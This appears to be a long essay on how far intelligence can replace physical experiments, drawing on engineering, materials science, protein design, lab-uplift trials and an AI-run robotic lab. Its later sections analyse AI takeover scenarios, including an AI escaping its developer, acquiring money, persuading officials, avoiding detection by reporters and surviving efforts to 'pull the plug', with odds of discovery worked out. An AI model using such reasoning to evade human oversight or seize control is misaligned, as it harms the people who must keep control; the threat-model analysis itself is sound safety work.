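With σ = 10 and a shared error of b = 3, one test is off by about 10.4, a hundred by 3.2 and a million by 3.0. More tests can't remove the shared error. Firing the Falcon engine a thousand times at sea level would not have revealed the weak push any better than firing it once. An engineer who thought of the problem could have fired the engine in a vacuum chamber instead, so intelligence could still have helped with the choice of test.

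Hedging is easy when only a few possibilities remain. Some people working on an early GPS satellite, launched in 1977, doubted that relativity would change the rate of its clock as predicted. Engineers therefore built in a correction that controllers could switch on from the ground. The controllers watched the clock for about three weeks, saw that the prediction was right and turned the correction on. A longer pause before stage separation would have been a similar hedge on Falcon 1. But ten yes-or-no unknowns that affect one another have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a design that copes with all of them may be too heavy or too expensive to build.

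Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year plan and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. The project is good evidence that clever people can reduce the delays from slow experiments, but it still took 13 years, so it does little to show that they can avoid such experiments.

### How the James Webb telescope worked first time

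The James Webb Space Telescope launched folded up on 25 December 2021. Over the next few weeks it opened a mirror 6.5 metres across and a sunshield the size of a tennis court, while travelling to a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth where no astronaut could repair it. Everything essential worked, although nobody had tried the complete unfolding sequence in space before.

The telescope had 344 single points of failure, places where one fault could have ended or badly damaged the mission. If each works with probability q and the faults are independent, the chance that all of them work is

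q³⁴⁴.

If each point works with probability q = 99.9%, the chance that they all work is 71%. To raise that to 95%, each point can fail at most about once in 6,700 attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 20,000 trials of each part without a failure. NASA could not test a sunshield 20,000 times, so its engineers had to rely heavily on calculation, safety margins and experience with similar parts. To that extent, the mission shows that thinking can replace a very large number of trials.

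Engineers still had to run some physical tests on the James Webb Space Telescope. In 2017 they kept its mirrors and instruments in a cold vacuum chamber for about 100 days. They also unfolded the sunshield on the ground, where it tore, and in 2018 a test that imitated the noise of a launch shook fasteners loose from the sunshield's cover. Either problem could have ruined the mission if it had first appeared in space. Planning began in the 1990s and work on the mirrors began in 2004, and the cost reached about $10 billion.

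Much of that time was lost to avoidable mistakes, over-optimistic plans and uneven funding, rather than spent waiting for physical tests. An independent review in 2018 found that avoidable human errors, including the use of the wrong solvent on the thruster valves, had delayed the project by about 18 months and added about $600 million to its cost. A more capable team could have avoided many of these mistakes and might have finished years sooner, but it would still have needed the 100 days in the cold chamber, or a quicker test that showed the same things.

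## Designing molecules and materials and testing them in the laboratory

Engineers could calculate much of the James Webb telescope's behavior because other people had already measured its materials. Someone designing a new molecule or material has no such measurements to use. In principle, they could calculate its properties from quantum mechanics, which governs the electrons and atomic nuclei in every ordinary substance and whose central equation physicists have known since 1926. But solving that equation exactly takes far too much computation, and even an exact solution would describe an ideal substance, which may differ from the sample made in the laboratory.

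### A known equation that nobody can solve exactly

The band gap of a material is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb, so engineers would like to predict it for crystals that nobody has made. Solving the Schrödinger equation would give the band gap for any arrangement of atoms, but every electron repels every other, so a physicist can't calculate each electron's behaviour separately.

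To store the full solution, a computer could divide space into K points along each of its three dimensions and record one number for every way of placing N electrons on those points:

numbers to store = K^(3N).

The smallest repeating unit of table salt has 28 electrons. Even with a very coarse grid of K = 10, the solution needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many of these numbers are duplicates because electrons are interchangeable, but far too many remain for any computer. If duplicates are counted, each extra electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so a machine with a thousand times the memory could handle only one more electron.

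Physicists therefore use approximations. A popular rough method, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons near each point as if they belonged to a uniform cloud. A better one, GW, models more carefully how the electrons respond to one another. For N electrons, computing time grows roughly as N³ with LDA and N⁴ with GW. Suppose a 128-core computer takes one minute to run LDA on 100 electrons, and the two methods differ only in how they scale.

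| Electrons | Rough method (LDA) | Better method (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16.7 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A computer ten times as fast would raise the number of electrons that GW could handle in two years from 1,000 to only about 1,800. GW takes longer than LDA, which often puts the band gap at half its true size or less, but GW is not exact either. In a 2006 comparison, the most careful version of GW was still wrong by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No practical method could guarantee a band gap within 1% of the true value.

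Predicting the band gap of an ideal crystal is limited by computation, because the positions of the atoms determine the gap. A cleverer physicist might find a better approximation, though nobody knows how much better one could be. But if a sample of the crystal is available, a laboratory can skip the calculation and measure the gap by shining light through it.

### The sample on the bench

The properties of a real block of silicon also depend on how its atoms are arranged and what impurities it contains. The band gap is about 1.1 electronvolts if the atoms form a regular crystal and closer to 1.7 if they are disordered, so knowing that the block is silicon isn't enough to determine its band gap. Impurities matter even more for some other properties. Adding one phosphorus atom for every billion silicon atoms makes pure silicon conduct electricity more than a thousand times better at room temperature.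 Somebody has to measure how much phosphorus a particular block contains, because it can't be calculated.

Limited computation and missing information therefore often constrain physical design at the same time, and each makes the other harder to deal with. When a new material performs worse than the calculation predicted, the approximation may be inaccurate or the sample may be impure, and the researcher has to find out which before correcting the problem.

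Inaccurate calculations are still useful for deciding what to test. Suppose a company has 10,000 candidate materials. It could use a rough simulation to discard 90% of them and a slower one to discard 90% of the rest, leaving 100 to make in the laboratory. The simulations only have to rank the candidates roughly correctly, though some good ones may be lost.

### What machine learning has changed since 2023

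Neural networks have made it much faster to screen candidate materials. In November 2023 Google DeepMind published 2.2 million crystal structures predicted by its GNoME system, and classed 380,000 of them as the most stable. But GNoME was trained on the results of approximate calculations. A network trained this way needs less computation than those calculations but reproduces their errors, so its predictions are no more accurate.

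To improve accuracy, developers need better training data. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft trained a network called Skala to supply the approximate part of a method in the same family as LDA, using the results of much more demanding calculations on small molecules. For the energy needed to pull such molecules apart, Skala came close to the accuracy of the more demanding method with roughly the computation of the simpler one. The researchers made progress against the computational limit by doing a lot of computation once and reusing the result. However, this result was for small molecules, and Skala does not give the band gap of an arbitrary crystal to within 1%. It also cannot be used to determine what impurities a sample contains.

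### AlphaFold and fifty years of measurements

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and most of them fold into a particular shape that largely determines what they can do. For many proteins, the order of the amino acids is enough to fix the shape, so a computer could in principle predict the shape from that order. There are far too many possible shapes to try one by one. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

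In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Its developers trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and placed in a public archive since 1971, instead of having it solve the equations of physics for each protein. Measuring one structure costs about $100,000 by a common estimate, so the training data would have cost some $17 billion.

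AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded shape, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. The program therefore draws on decades of human experiments and on a much longer evolutionary record of which proteins kept organisms alive.

Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold in 2022 against critics who had doubted that even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without planet-sized computers. He was right on that point, since a problem that seemed to take too long to compute turned out to have a shortcut, as happened with HAWK. But AlphaFold is poor evidence that intelligence can do without experiments, because the shortcut depended on so many of them. Knowing a protein's usual shape is also not the same as knowing how it moves, what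 else it will stick to and what it will do in a living cell. Scientists have far fewer measurements of these things for a program to learn from.

### How often designed proteins work

Protein designers work in the opposite direction. They start with what the protein should do, such as attach to a molecule on a cancer cell, and look for a chain that will do it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, mentions the release of RFdiffusion3, a new version of a leading design program, in its review of spring 2026. The review, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), describes progress across AI tools for biology as steady and incremental.

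机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) reports that Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours in a recent Anthropic project. After computer screening, a laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 (about 8%) met the preset target for binding.

If each tested design independently has a probability p of working, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

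n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Success rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 8% | 36 |

At a success rate of 8%, a laboratory can expect to find a binding protein within a few dozen tests, which many laboratories could run. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 8% would save nearly 3,000 tests, but laboratory testing would still be necessary. Some targets are also much harder than others, so an average success rate can mislead.

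The 8% does not show how well Claude chose which designs to test. About one design in 1,500 reached the laboratory, and researchers would also have to test a random sample of the rejects to measure how much the selection helped. Binding is also only an early step for a medicine, which must reach the right part of the body, last long enough to work and do no serious harm. The tests for these take much longer.

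### Novices with AI models in a laboratory

Someone still has to run the tests, and laboratory work takes skills, called tacit knowledge, that written instructions rarely describe in full. For example, an experienced technician can see that cells look unhealthy without being able to list the signs. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle for beginners, a model that can supply everything in the textbooks may not help them much.

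By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models also raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on biology tasks done entirely on a computer.

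The research organisation Active Site then ran a laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that modelled the production of a virus, with a type used in gene therapy as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

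| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to complete all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The expectations come from a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters. People with and without models both did much worse than the respondents predicted, and on the core tasks four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. As a group they also got further into the procedures, and those who succeeded in growing cells did so about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

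The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives it some confidence that there was no large effect. That seems fair for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

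The participants' opinions seemed to support the idea that hands-on skill was the obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to put into words. The people with models trusted them less as the weeks went by, and those who used them most did no better at growing cells than the others.

### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

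A second review of the records changed the interpretation of these results. In one core task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied set, choose a method for joining them, and then join them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the group with models as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them got the right result, so nearly all the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work.

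In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) present a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that many of the 56 people had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones. They checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

| Participants with access to models | Number |
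|---|---|
| In the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials for the task | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Got the right result | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had chosen a combination that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 41% did, compared with 21% of the original 56. The true success rate of the manual step may be lower than 41%, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Some of those who chose badly might have failed even with a workable combination.

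The participants' conversations with the models show that some of the bad choices came from the models' advice, which was often wrong. The participants had the full sequence of every supplied piece and of the products they were supposed to make, and the right choice could be worked out from those sequences without a new experiment. By the definitions used for ciphers and source code, this part of the laboratory task was therefore limited by computation, which the models of 2025 did badly.

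Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find a larger benefit. That prediction is reasonable, but better advice would only mean that more people start lab work with a workable plan. The trial's main result also still holds, because the people with models did no better on the core tasks, whatever the cause.

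The other 17 failures probably came from the manual work, and here too somebody had the missing knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, 2026) object to treating tacit knowledge as a single obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. The trial gives their view some support. Its organisers expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it in eight weeks.

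A beginner can learn a technician's skills through practice or from a teacher, which takes time but requires no new discovery. Some facts, such as how a newly designed molecule will behave in a patient, can't be taught because no one knows them yet. The trial tested only procedures that experts already knew how to carry out, so its results are little evidence of how much AI can speed up research into such unknowns.

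### Six rounds in a robotic laboratory

Robots can do much of the manual work, and an AI system can learn directly from the results. OpenAI tried this with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs an automated laboratory in Boston. They aimed to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells, by mixing extract from broken-up bacteria with DNA and other chemicals. The test protein glows, so an instrument can measure how much of it each mixture made.

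*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six rounds of work over six months. In each round GPT-5 proposed mixtures, a program rejected any that the robots could not make, the robots made and measured the rest, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures. OpenAI's own summary, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), puts the total at over 36,000.

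The cost fell to $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the $698 of the best published recipe, and the yield per litre was 27% higher. The system could not have relied on trying every mixture. Twenty ingredients in five possible amounts each would allow 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, mixtures, and even 30,000 is a tiny sample of those.

The four questions have mixed answers here:

- Nobody can see the system in full, because the bacterial extract contains a great many substances in amounts that vary from batch to batch.
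- Each trial uses a fiftieth of a millilitre of liquid and about 20 hours, and the robots can run thousands side by side.
- The glow provides an automatic check on how much protein a mixture has made.
- Results carry over poorly from one container to another. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the plates that the robots used for most of the tests, probably because less oxygen reached it there.

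The project shows how far parallel testing can make up for slow reactions. Running 29,527 tests of 20 hours each one after another would take 67 years. With enough equipment to run all the tests in a round at once, the six rounds would need only five days of reaction time. Most of the six months must have gone on other things, such as preparing materials and waiting for machines, so a better-run laboratory could go much faster before reaction time became the limit.

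Noise was another obstacle, because repeated measurements of the same mixture on a plate could at first vary by more than 40%. The robots made four copies of each mixture, and averaging four measurements halves the random error, which left about 20%. A recipe that was really 10% better would have been hard to spot. GPT-5 pointed out the problem in its laboratory notes, and Ginkgo's staff changed some of the solutions so that the robots could measure them out more accurately. The typical variation fell to 17%, or 8.5% after averaging.

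It is hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5's reasoning. After the third round, the staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper with the best existing recipe. The fourth round went much better, but because all these changes were made at once, their effects can't be separated. GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients that turned out to be important in that paper before it received the paper, which is some evidence of useful reasoning. A stronger test would compare GPT-5 with an ordinary optimisation program given the same robots and number of trials.

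OpenAI notes that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that people still had to handle materials and improve procedures. Automatic checks in a robotic laboratory can also be wrong. In November 2023, the team behind A-Lab in Berkeley announced that its robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray measurements and argued that none of the compounds was new, partly because the software had misread the patterns. Determining whether a powder is a new substance takes more interpretation than testing a glowing protein, whose brightness is nearly a direct measure of success.

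### Better instruments or better reasoning

Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that fitting 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, as Amodei hopes, will require much faster experiments and better data. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* notes that a hobbyist can build a home alarm in a weekend for under $100, whereas biological processes take hours or days. Part of the delay also comes from how biologists buy their tools, because an industry built on patents and high profit margins has less reason to make experiments cheap.

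Alex Plesa, who has spent ten years building models of how human cells age, argues in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (2026) that some of the most important experiments are impossible at any price, because no single instrument is fast, measures many variables and also keeps the cell alive. A biologist can make three or four kinds of protein glow and watch them in a living cell, but measuring the activity of thousands of genes requires breaking the cell open, which kills it and gives only one snapshot.

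A simple example shows why more snapshots may not help. Suppose that at any moment half of the cells in a dish have a certain gene switched on. Perhaps each cell stays permanently on or off, or perhaps every cell keeps switching back and forth. If a biologist destroys a fresh batch of cells every hour, half of each batch will be on in both cases:

P(snapshots | fixed cells) = P(snapshots | switching cells).

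A million more snapshots would not help a superintelligence tell the two apart, but following one living cell for a day might. Plesa's historical example is the voltage clamp, which holds the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane steady and records the current needed to do so. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it to work out how nerve cells produce their signals, and their equations still predict nerve impulses.

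The opposing view is that laboratories make poor use of the instruments they have. *Research planner for biology* argues that the main obstacles are planning and troubleshooting, and that a robot's speed helps little if the experiment has a serious flaw. The DNA task in Active Site's trial is a good example, since skilled lab work could not make up for a plan that was bound to fail.

AI systems have begun to help scientists interpret the data they already have. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), immunologists describe giving GPT-5 Pro their laboratory data on immune cells. The model drew conclusions that they had missed, and some of the follow-up experiments it proposed gave the results it had predicted. This case shows that specialists can overlook findings in existing data, though scientists who report such cases have usually picked a success.

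AI agents did less well in *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a systematic test based on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agents were given everything the laboratory had known at the time and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right new one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it. The criteria follow what each laboratory decided, which may not always have been the best choice, so an agent with a better idea could lose marks.

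Plesa says that biology is no longer short of ideas because neural networks can now find patterns without a theory. The LabBench scores suggest that this is premature. An agent that can't choose the next experiment will also make poor use of a better microscope. But the two views also concern different questions. Better reasoning can help immediately when existing data contain the answer or a known type of experiment would reveal it. If two explanations predict exactly the same measurements, however, only a new kind of measurement can decide between them. Reasoning can help to invent the instrument, but somebody then has to build and use it.

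Better reasoning will probably bring gains sooner than better measurement tools, because developers can improve a model faster than engineers can invent a way to watch a thousand genes in a living cell. The gains from reasoning are likely to be uneven. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) suggests that if AI stops making dramatic advances, some tasks might go 10 or 100 times faster, while novel experiment design and conceptual understanding would speed up only a little.

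A discovery Anthropic announced in September 2026 illustrates the difference. About 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database and, mostly on their own, found a previously unknown system of enzymes that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The sequences were already in the database, so finding the system took only a search. But *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that the company's experts do not know what the system does.

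## Which steps of an AI takeover more intelligence would speed up first

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Several writers have published scenarios of how this might happen, and the scenarios differ greatly in their mix of digital and physical work.

The plan Yudkowsky sketched in June 2022 is almost entirely physical. The AI designs microscopic machines by reasoning alone and gets an unsuspecting person to assemble the first ones. The machines multiply and spread, then kill everyone at the same moment. He called this plan a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would find something at least as good.

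Yudkowsky and Soares tell a slower story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their fictional AI, Sable, escapes from the company that made it, gets money online and uses people who don't know whom they are working for. It later releases an engineered disease, and the survivors depend on it for treatment while robots gradually take over their work.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario with dates and two alternative endings. Humans lose control in the ending where an American company keeps racing against a Chinese rival.

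| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI matches the best human programmers and works much faster |
| September 2027 | AI makes research on algorithms 50 times as fast |
| December 2027 | AI advises most senior officials, and humans have their last plausible chance to keep control |
| End of 2028 | Factories built under AI direction turn out a million robots a month |
| Mid-2030 | AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons |

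The forecasters added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The order of events is more useful here than the dates. In their scenario, the AI takes nine months to get from expert programming to effective control, mostly through digital work, and about another 30 months to build an economy that can run without people. The second stage takes longer partly because the AI waits until it is almost certain to win.

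### Six kinds of step

These scenarios consist of about six kinds of step. The four questions give a rough idea of how much each kind would gain from more intelligence.

| Kind of step | Can the AI see the system in full? | Cost of a trial | Automatic check? | Do results on a copy carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tools such as exploits | Yes, if it has the program | Very low | Usually | Mostly |
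| Breaking into networks | No, but it can look up many facts once inside | Little money, but a risk of alarm | For access, but not for whether anyone noticed | Partly |
| Improving AI | Yes, though it can't easily predict results | Computer time, sometimes a great deal | For scores, but not for good judgement | Partly, from small models to large |
| Getting money and computing power | Partly, since other people's plans are hidden | Low for small sums, high for new chips | Yes, for money received | Well for some software, poorly for markets |
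| Influencing people | No | Low per message, but people can report it | Sometimes | Better for crowds than for individuals |
| Physical production and weapons | No | High | Varies | Least well for new designs |

The rows are ordered roughly from the steps that more intelligence would speed up first to those it would speed up last. Writing software tools comes first because an AI can fail thousands of times in private. Breaking into poorly defended networks comes next, and AI has already begun to speed it up. Breaking into well-defended networks comes later because an intruder has to learn how they work without alerting anyone.

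Improving AI is harder to place in this order. Agents already do much of the engineering, but large experiments take a lot of computing power. *AI 2027* assumes that this bottleneck is severe. In September 2027, its fictional company runs 300,000 copies of an AI at 50 times human thinking speed, which is as much thinking as 15 million people could do, but its research on algorithms becomes only 50 times as fast. A 50-fold gain would still help with every other kind of step, so improving AI matters more than its place in the order suggests.

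An AI could earn or steal money in minutes and rent computers the same day, but making new chips takes months, even if the factory already exists. It could rent a few thousand processors, but if it needed more than the world had, it would have to wait for factories to make them.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, also predicts in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI will frighten people with hacking before bioterrorism. His reasons are that AI is improving especially fast at code, hackers need no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. The last reason concerns people who misuse AI, so it doesn't apply to an AI acting on its own. The first may partly reflect how easily developers can train AI on code. The lack of supplies is the reason most likely to hold for any AI.

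### Influence over people

Influence is a mixed case because missing information matters more when the AI needs one particular person than when any willing person will do. Suppose one person in a thousand would agree to an odd request from a stranger online. An AI that asks 3,000 people has a 95% chance of finding at least one who agrees. It doesn't need to understand any of them well, because their replies show who is willing.

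But if one person in a thousand would also report the request, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 3,000 will report it. More intelligence could help the AI write a more convincing request or choose whom to ask. The AI could also avoid the problem by making requests that nobody would think to report, such as an offer of ordinary paid work.

An AI that needs one particular official's consent can't make up for refusals by approaching other people. It faces the same difficulty as the system that had one guess at an employee's password, because much of what would persuade the official may not be recorded anywhere. Simulated conversations would help only as far as the simulated official resembled the real one.

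Astral Codex Ten treats persuasion as an ordinary skill that some people learn faster than others, and argues that the best humans are unlikely to be near the limit. Human running ability follows a bell curve, with Usain Bolt far out at one end. If there were a natural speed limit of 15 miles an hour, many athletes would be bunched just below it. Charisma seems to be distributed like running ability, which suggests that the most charismatic person alive is at the edge of the human range rather than at a natural limit.

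This is a reasonable argument that an AI could be more persuasive than any human, but it gives little indication of how much more, or of how far skill can make up for not knowing the person. Running speed is also easier to measure than persuasiveness, because a politician's success depends heavily on luck and circumstances.

The AI in *AI 2027* practises office politics and lobbying, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still make sense if it were only as good at them as a typical corporate lobbyist. Its main advantage is information. A lack of information limits its influence at first, but people supply much of what it needs. The company gives it access to internal messages and email, and officials then talk to it for hours every day. By the time it needs their support, it knows a great deal about what each of them wants.

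### A plan that takes 1,000 days

Suppose a plan needs 300 days of thinking and coding followed by 700 days of physical work. If AI makes the first part *a* times as fast and the second part *b* times as fast, the whole plan takes

300/a + 700/b days.

| Change | Thinking and coding | Physical work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 days | 700 days | 1,000 days |
| Thinking and coding 100 times faster | 3 days | 700 days | 703 days |
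| Physical work also halved | 3 days | 350 days | 353 days |

A hundredfold gain in the digital part makes the whole plan only 1.4 times as fast, and an infinite gain would save just three more days. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of arithmetic in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, where they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, 60 of which are spent shopping.

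They disagree with the sceptics about the last row of the table. Once thinking takes almost no time, an AI has good reason to think more about how to shorten the physical work. Cutting the 700 days by 43% saves as much time as eliminating the other 300. In this example, intelligence is therefore more useful for avoiding or combining experiments than for reasoning faster.

Whether an AI could halve the days spent on physical work depends on how much of that time is avoidable delay. In the robotic laboratory that used GPT-5, most of the delay was avoidable, so better planning could have saved a lot of time. The processing steps in a chip factory leave much less time to save.

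The example also assumes that the two parts happen in sequence. If the physical work could have started on day one, the original plan would have taken only 700 days, and faster thinking alone would have saved no time. By contrast, a plan with only digital steps could shrink from 1,000 days to ten.

### What experiments cost a secret plan

If an AI could work out every detail in advance, a physical plan might take days or weeks, and people would have almost no time to react. Experiments slow the plan down because each one needs equipment, materials and people. An AI working in secret might also have to find premises and invent a cover story before it could begin.

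Having to experiment also means accepting mistakes, because errors in approximate calculations may show up only in the real world. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an 80% chance of working the first time. The chance that all five do is

0.8⁵ = 33%.

If the AI can try each step twice, and a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the chance that all five steps succeed rises to 0.96⁵, or 82%. Being able to retry is therefore very valuable to an AI, but a second attempt is no use after a failure that reveals the plan.

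Discovery is probably the most serious risk. Suppose each day of physical work carries a 0.2% chance that someone notices. An AI would then have about a 25% chance of going unnoticed for 700 days and about a 50% chance for 350 days, so halving the time would double its chance. It might gain much less if it saved time by running twice as many tests at once, because each extra test could also be noticed.

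If a dangerous plan requires a series of unusual experiments, laboratories and suppliers could watch for them. Yudkowsky's 2022 plan looks especially weak by this standard because it relies on several inventions that nobody has built, each depending on the one before, and it has to succeed nearly everywhere at once.

However, the argument assumes that the AI has to hide. In *AI 2027*, governments that fear their rivals invite the AI to build laboratories and weapons factories, where it can run as many experiments as it likes without raising suspicion. An AI that people trust would still lose time to experiments and make mistakes, but discovery would be much less of a risk.

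### Pencils, factories and human hands

*Contra EY* argues more broadly that an AI would depend on people for physical production. It draws on an old essay about making a pencil, which involves tens of millions of people and requires timber, graphite from Sri Lanka, rubber from Indonesia, lacquer, metal, and the ships, railways and power stations used to produce and transport them. A computer is far more complicated, so an AI that killed or alienated the people in its supply chain would soon run out of spare parts. *Contra EY* predicts that AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead.

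Taking over existing factories wouldn't let an AI make new products quickly. A reader quoted in *Contra EY* points out that even highly automated factories make a fixed set of products. People have to bring in raw materials, test or assemble the results, and adjust the machines to make anything else. An AI that bought a factory or bribed its owner would still have to wait for new tools.

The figure of 30 years comes from the history of inventions. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Messenger-RNA vaccines took 36 years to get from the first laboratory synthesis to mass production. But once that groundwork existed, Moderna made its first batch of a COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. So 30 years is a plausible guess for a wholly new kind of machine built by human engineers, but a poor guide to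 how soon an AI could have more robots of a familiar kind.

The main reply is that an AI with money or authority can direct existing workers and factories without replacing them. In *AI 2027*, human workers build the new factories for high wages while the AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Digital gains then speed up physical work indirectly, because the AI can use them to pay for that work and organise it better.

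In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers Ford's Willow Run bomber factory as a precedent for rapid industrial conversion. The US government asked Ford to build it during the Second World War, and three years later it was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money, government support, able managers and existing factories to draw on. An AI might have all of these, and the scenario assumes it could complete a similar conversion in one year. Alexander says he is sceptical of the one-year figure, and Willow Run doesn't directly support it. The factory shows what willing people can do in three years under able management, but not which delays better managers could have avoided.

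The later growth of the robot economy is more doubtful. *AI 2027* estimates that the new factories would double in size about once a year if they had to supply themselves, and faster while they could trade with the human economy. At one doubling a year, output would grow only 2.8-fold between the end of 2028 and mid-2030, and a hundredfold expansion would take more than six years. The scenario has factories spreading across large parts of the ocean by early 2030, which requires much faster growth. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that plants and insects can double in weeks. This shows that fast reproduction is physically possible, but not that engineers could, within two years, build factories that reproduce that quickly.

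*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, which covers everything a person could do remotely. It combines the two with the same kind of formula that sceptics apply to research labour and computing power. If production needs both sectors, a fixed stock of machines and buildings limits what extra intelligence can add. For example, a smarter controller can reduce waste in a car factory, but the machines still have a top speed.

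Their model also predicts that automation will usually push workers out of the intelligence sector and into physical jobs. This counts against the argument, since an AI that wanted to hire people for physical work might find plenty of them looking for it. The limit also applies only while the physical stock stays fixed. An AI could raise the limit by spending its income on new factories, though only as fast as people and machines could build them.

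### Whether digital steps could be enough

An AI could control people without having its own supply chain. Human rulers also depend on farmers and electricians, and remain in charge as long as enough people obey them. In *AI 2027*, humans lose control in December 2027, a year before factories produce robots in large numbers. By then the AI has the trust of the company and the government, and the officials who could stop it don't want to.

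That control is fragile at first. The scenario's AI decides against an open coup because humans could still "pull the plug". An AI needs electricity and repairs to keep running, and people could cut these off because they can survive, however badly, without computers. Digital steps alone could therefore give an AI power only for as long as people cooperate or fail to notice. To withstand a determined effort to remove it, the AI would need physical force or people willing to use force on its behalf.

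If a takeover requires an independent robot economy, the slow physical work gives people years to act. Those years don't help if an AI can first gain enough influence to stop people from acting. People would then have to notice during the fast digital steps that they are losing control, while they can still act.

*Contra EY* also considers an AI that only wants to kill people and doesn't care about its own survival. Such an AI wouldn't need a supply chain. *Contra EY* argues that its options would either be ones humans already have, such as provoking a nuclear war, or require long physical development. The options humans already have are still worrying, because an AI could make an existing danger more likely without inventing anything. The result would be a catastrophe rather than a takeover, because nobody would be left in control.

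### Whether defenders gain as much

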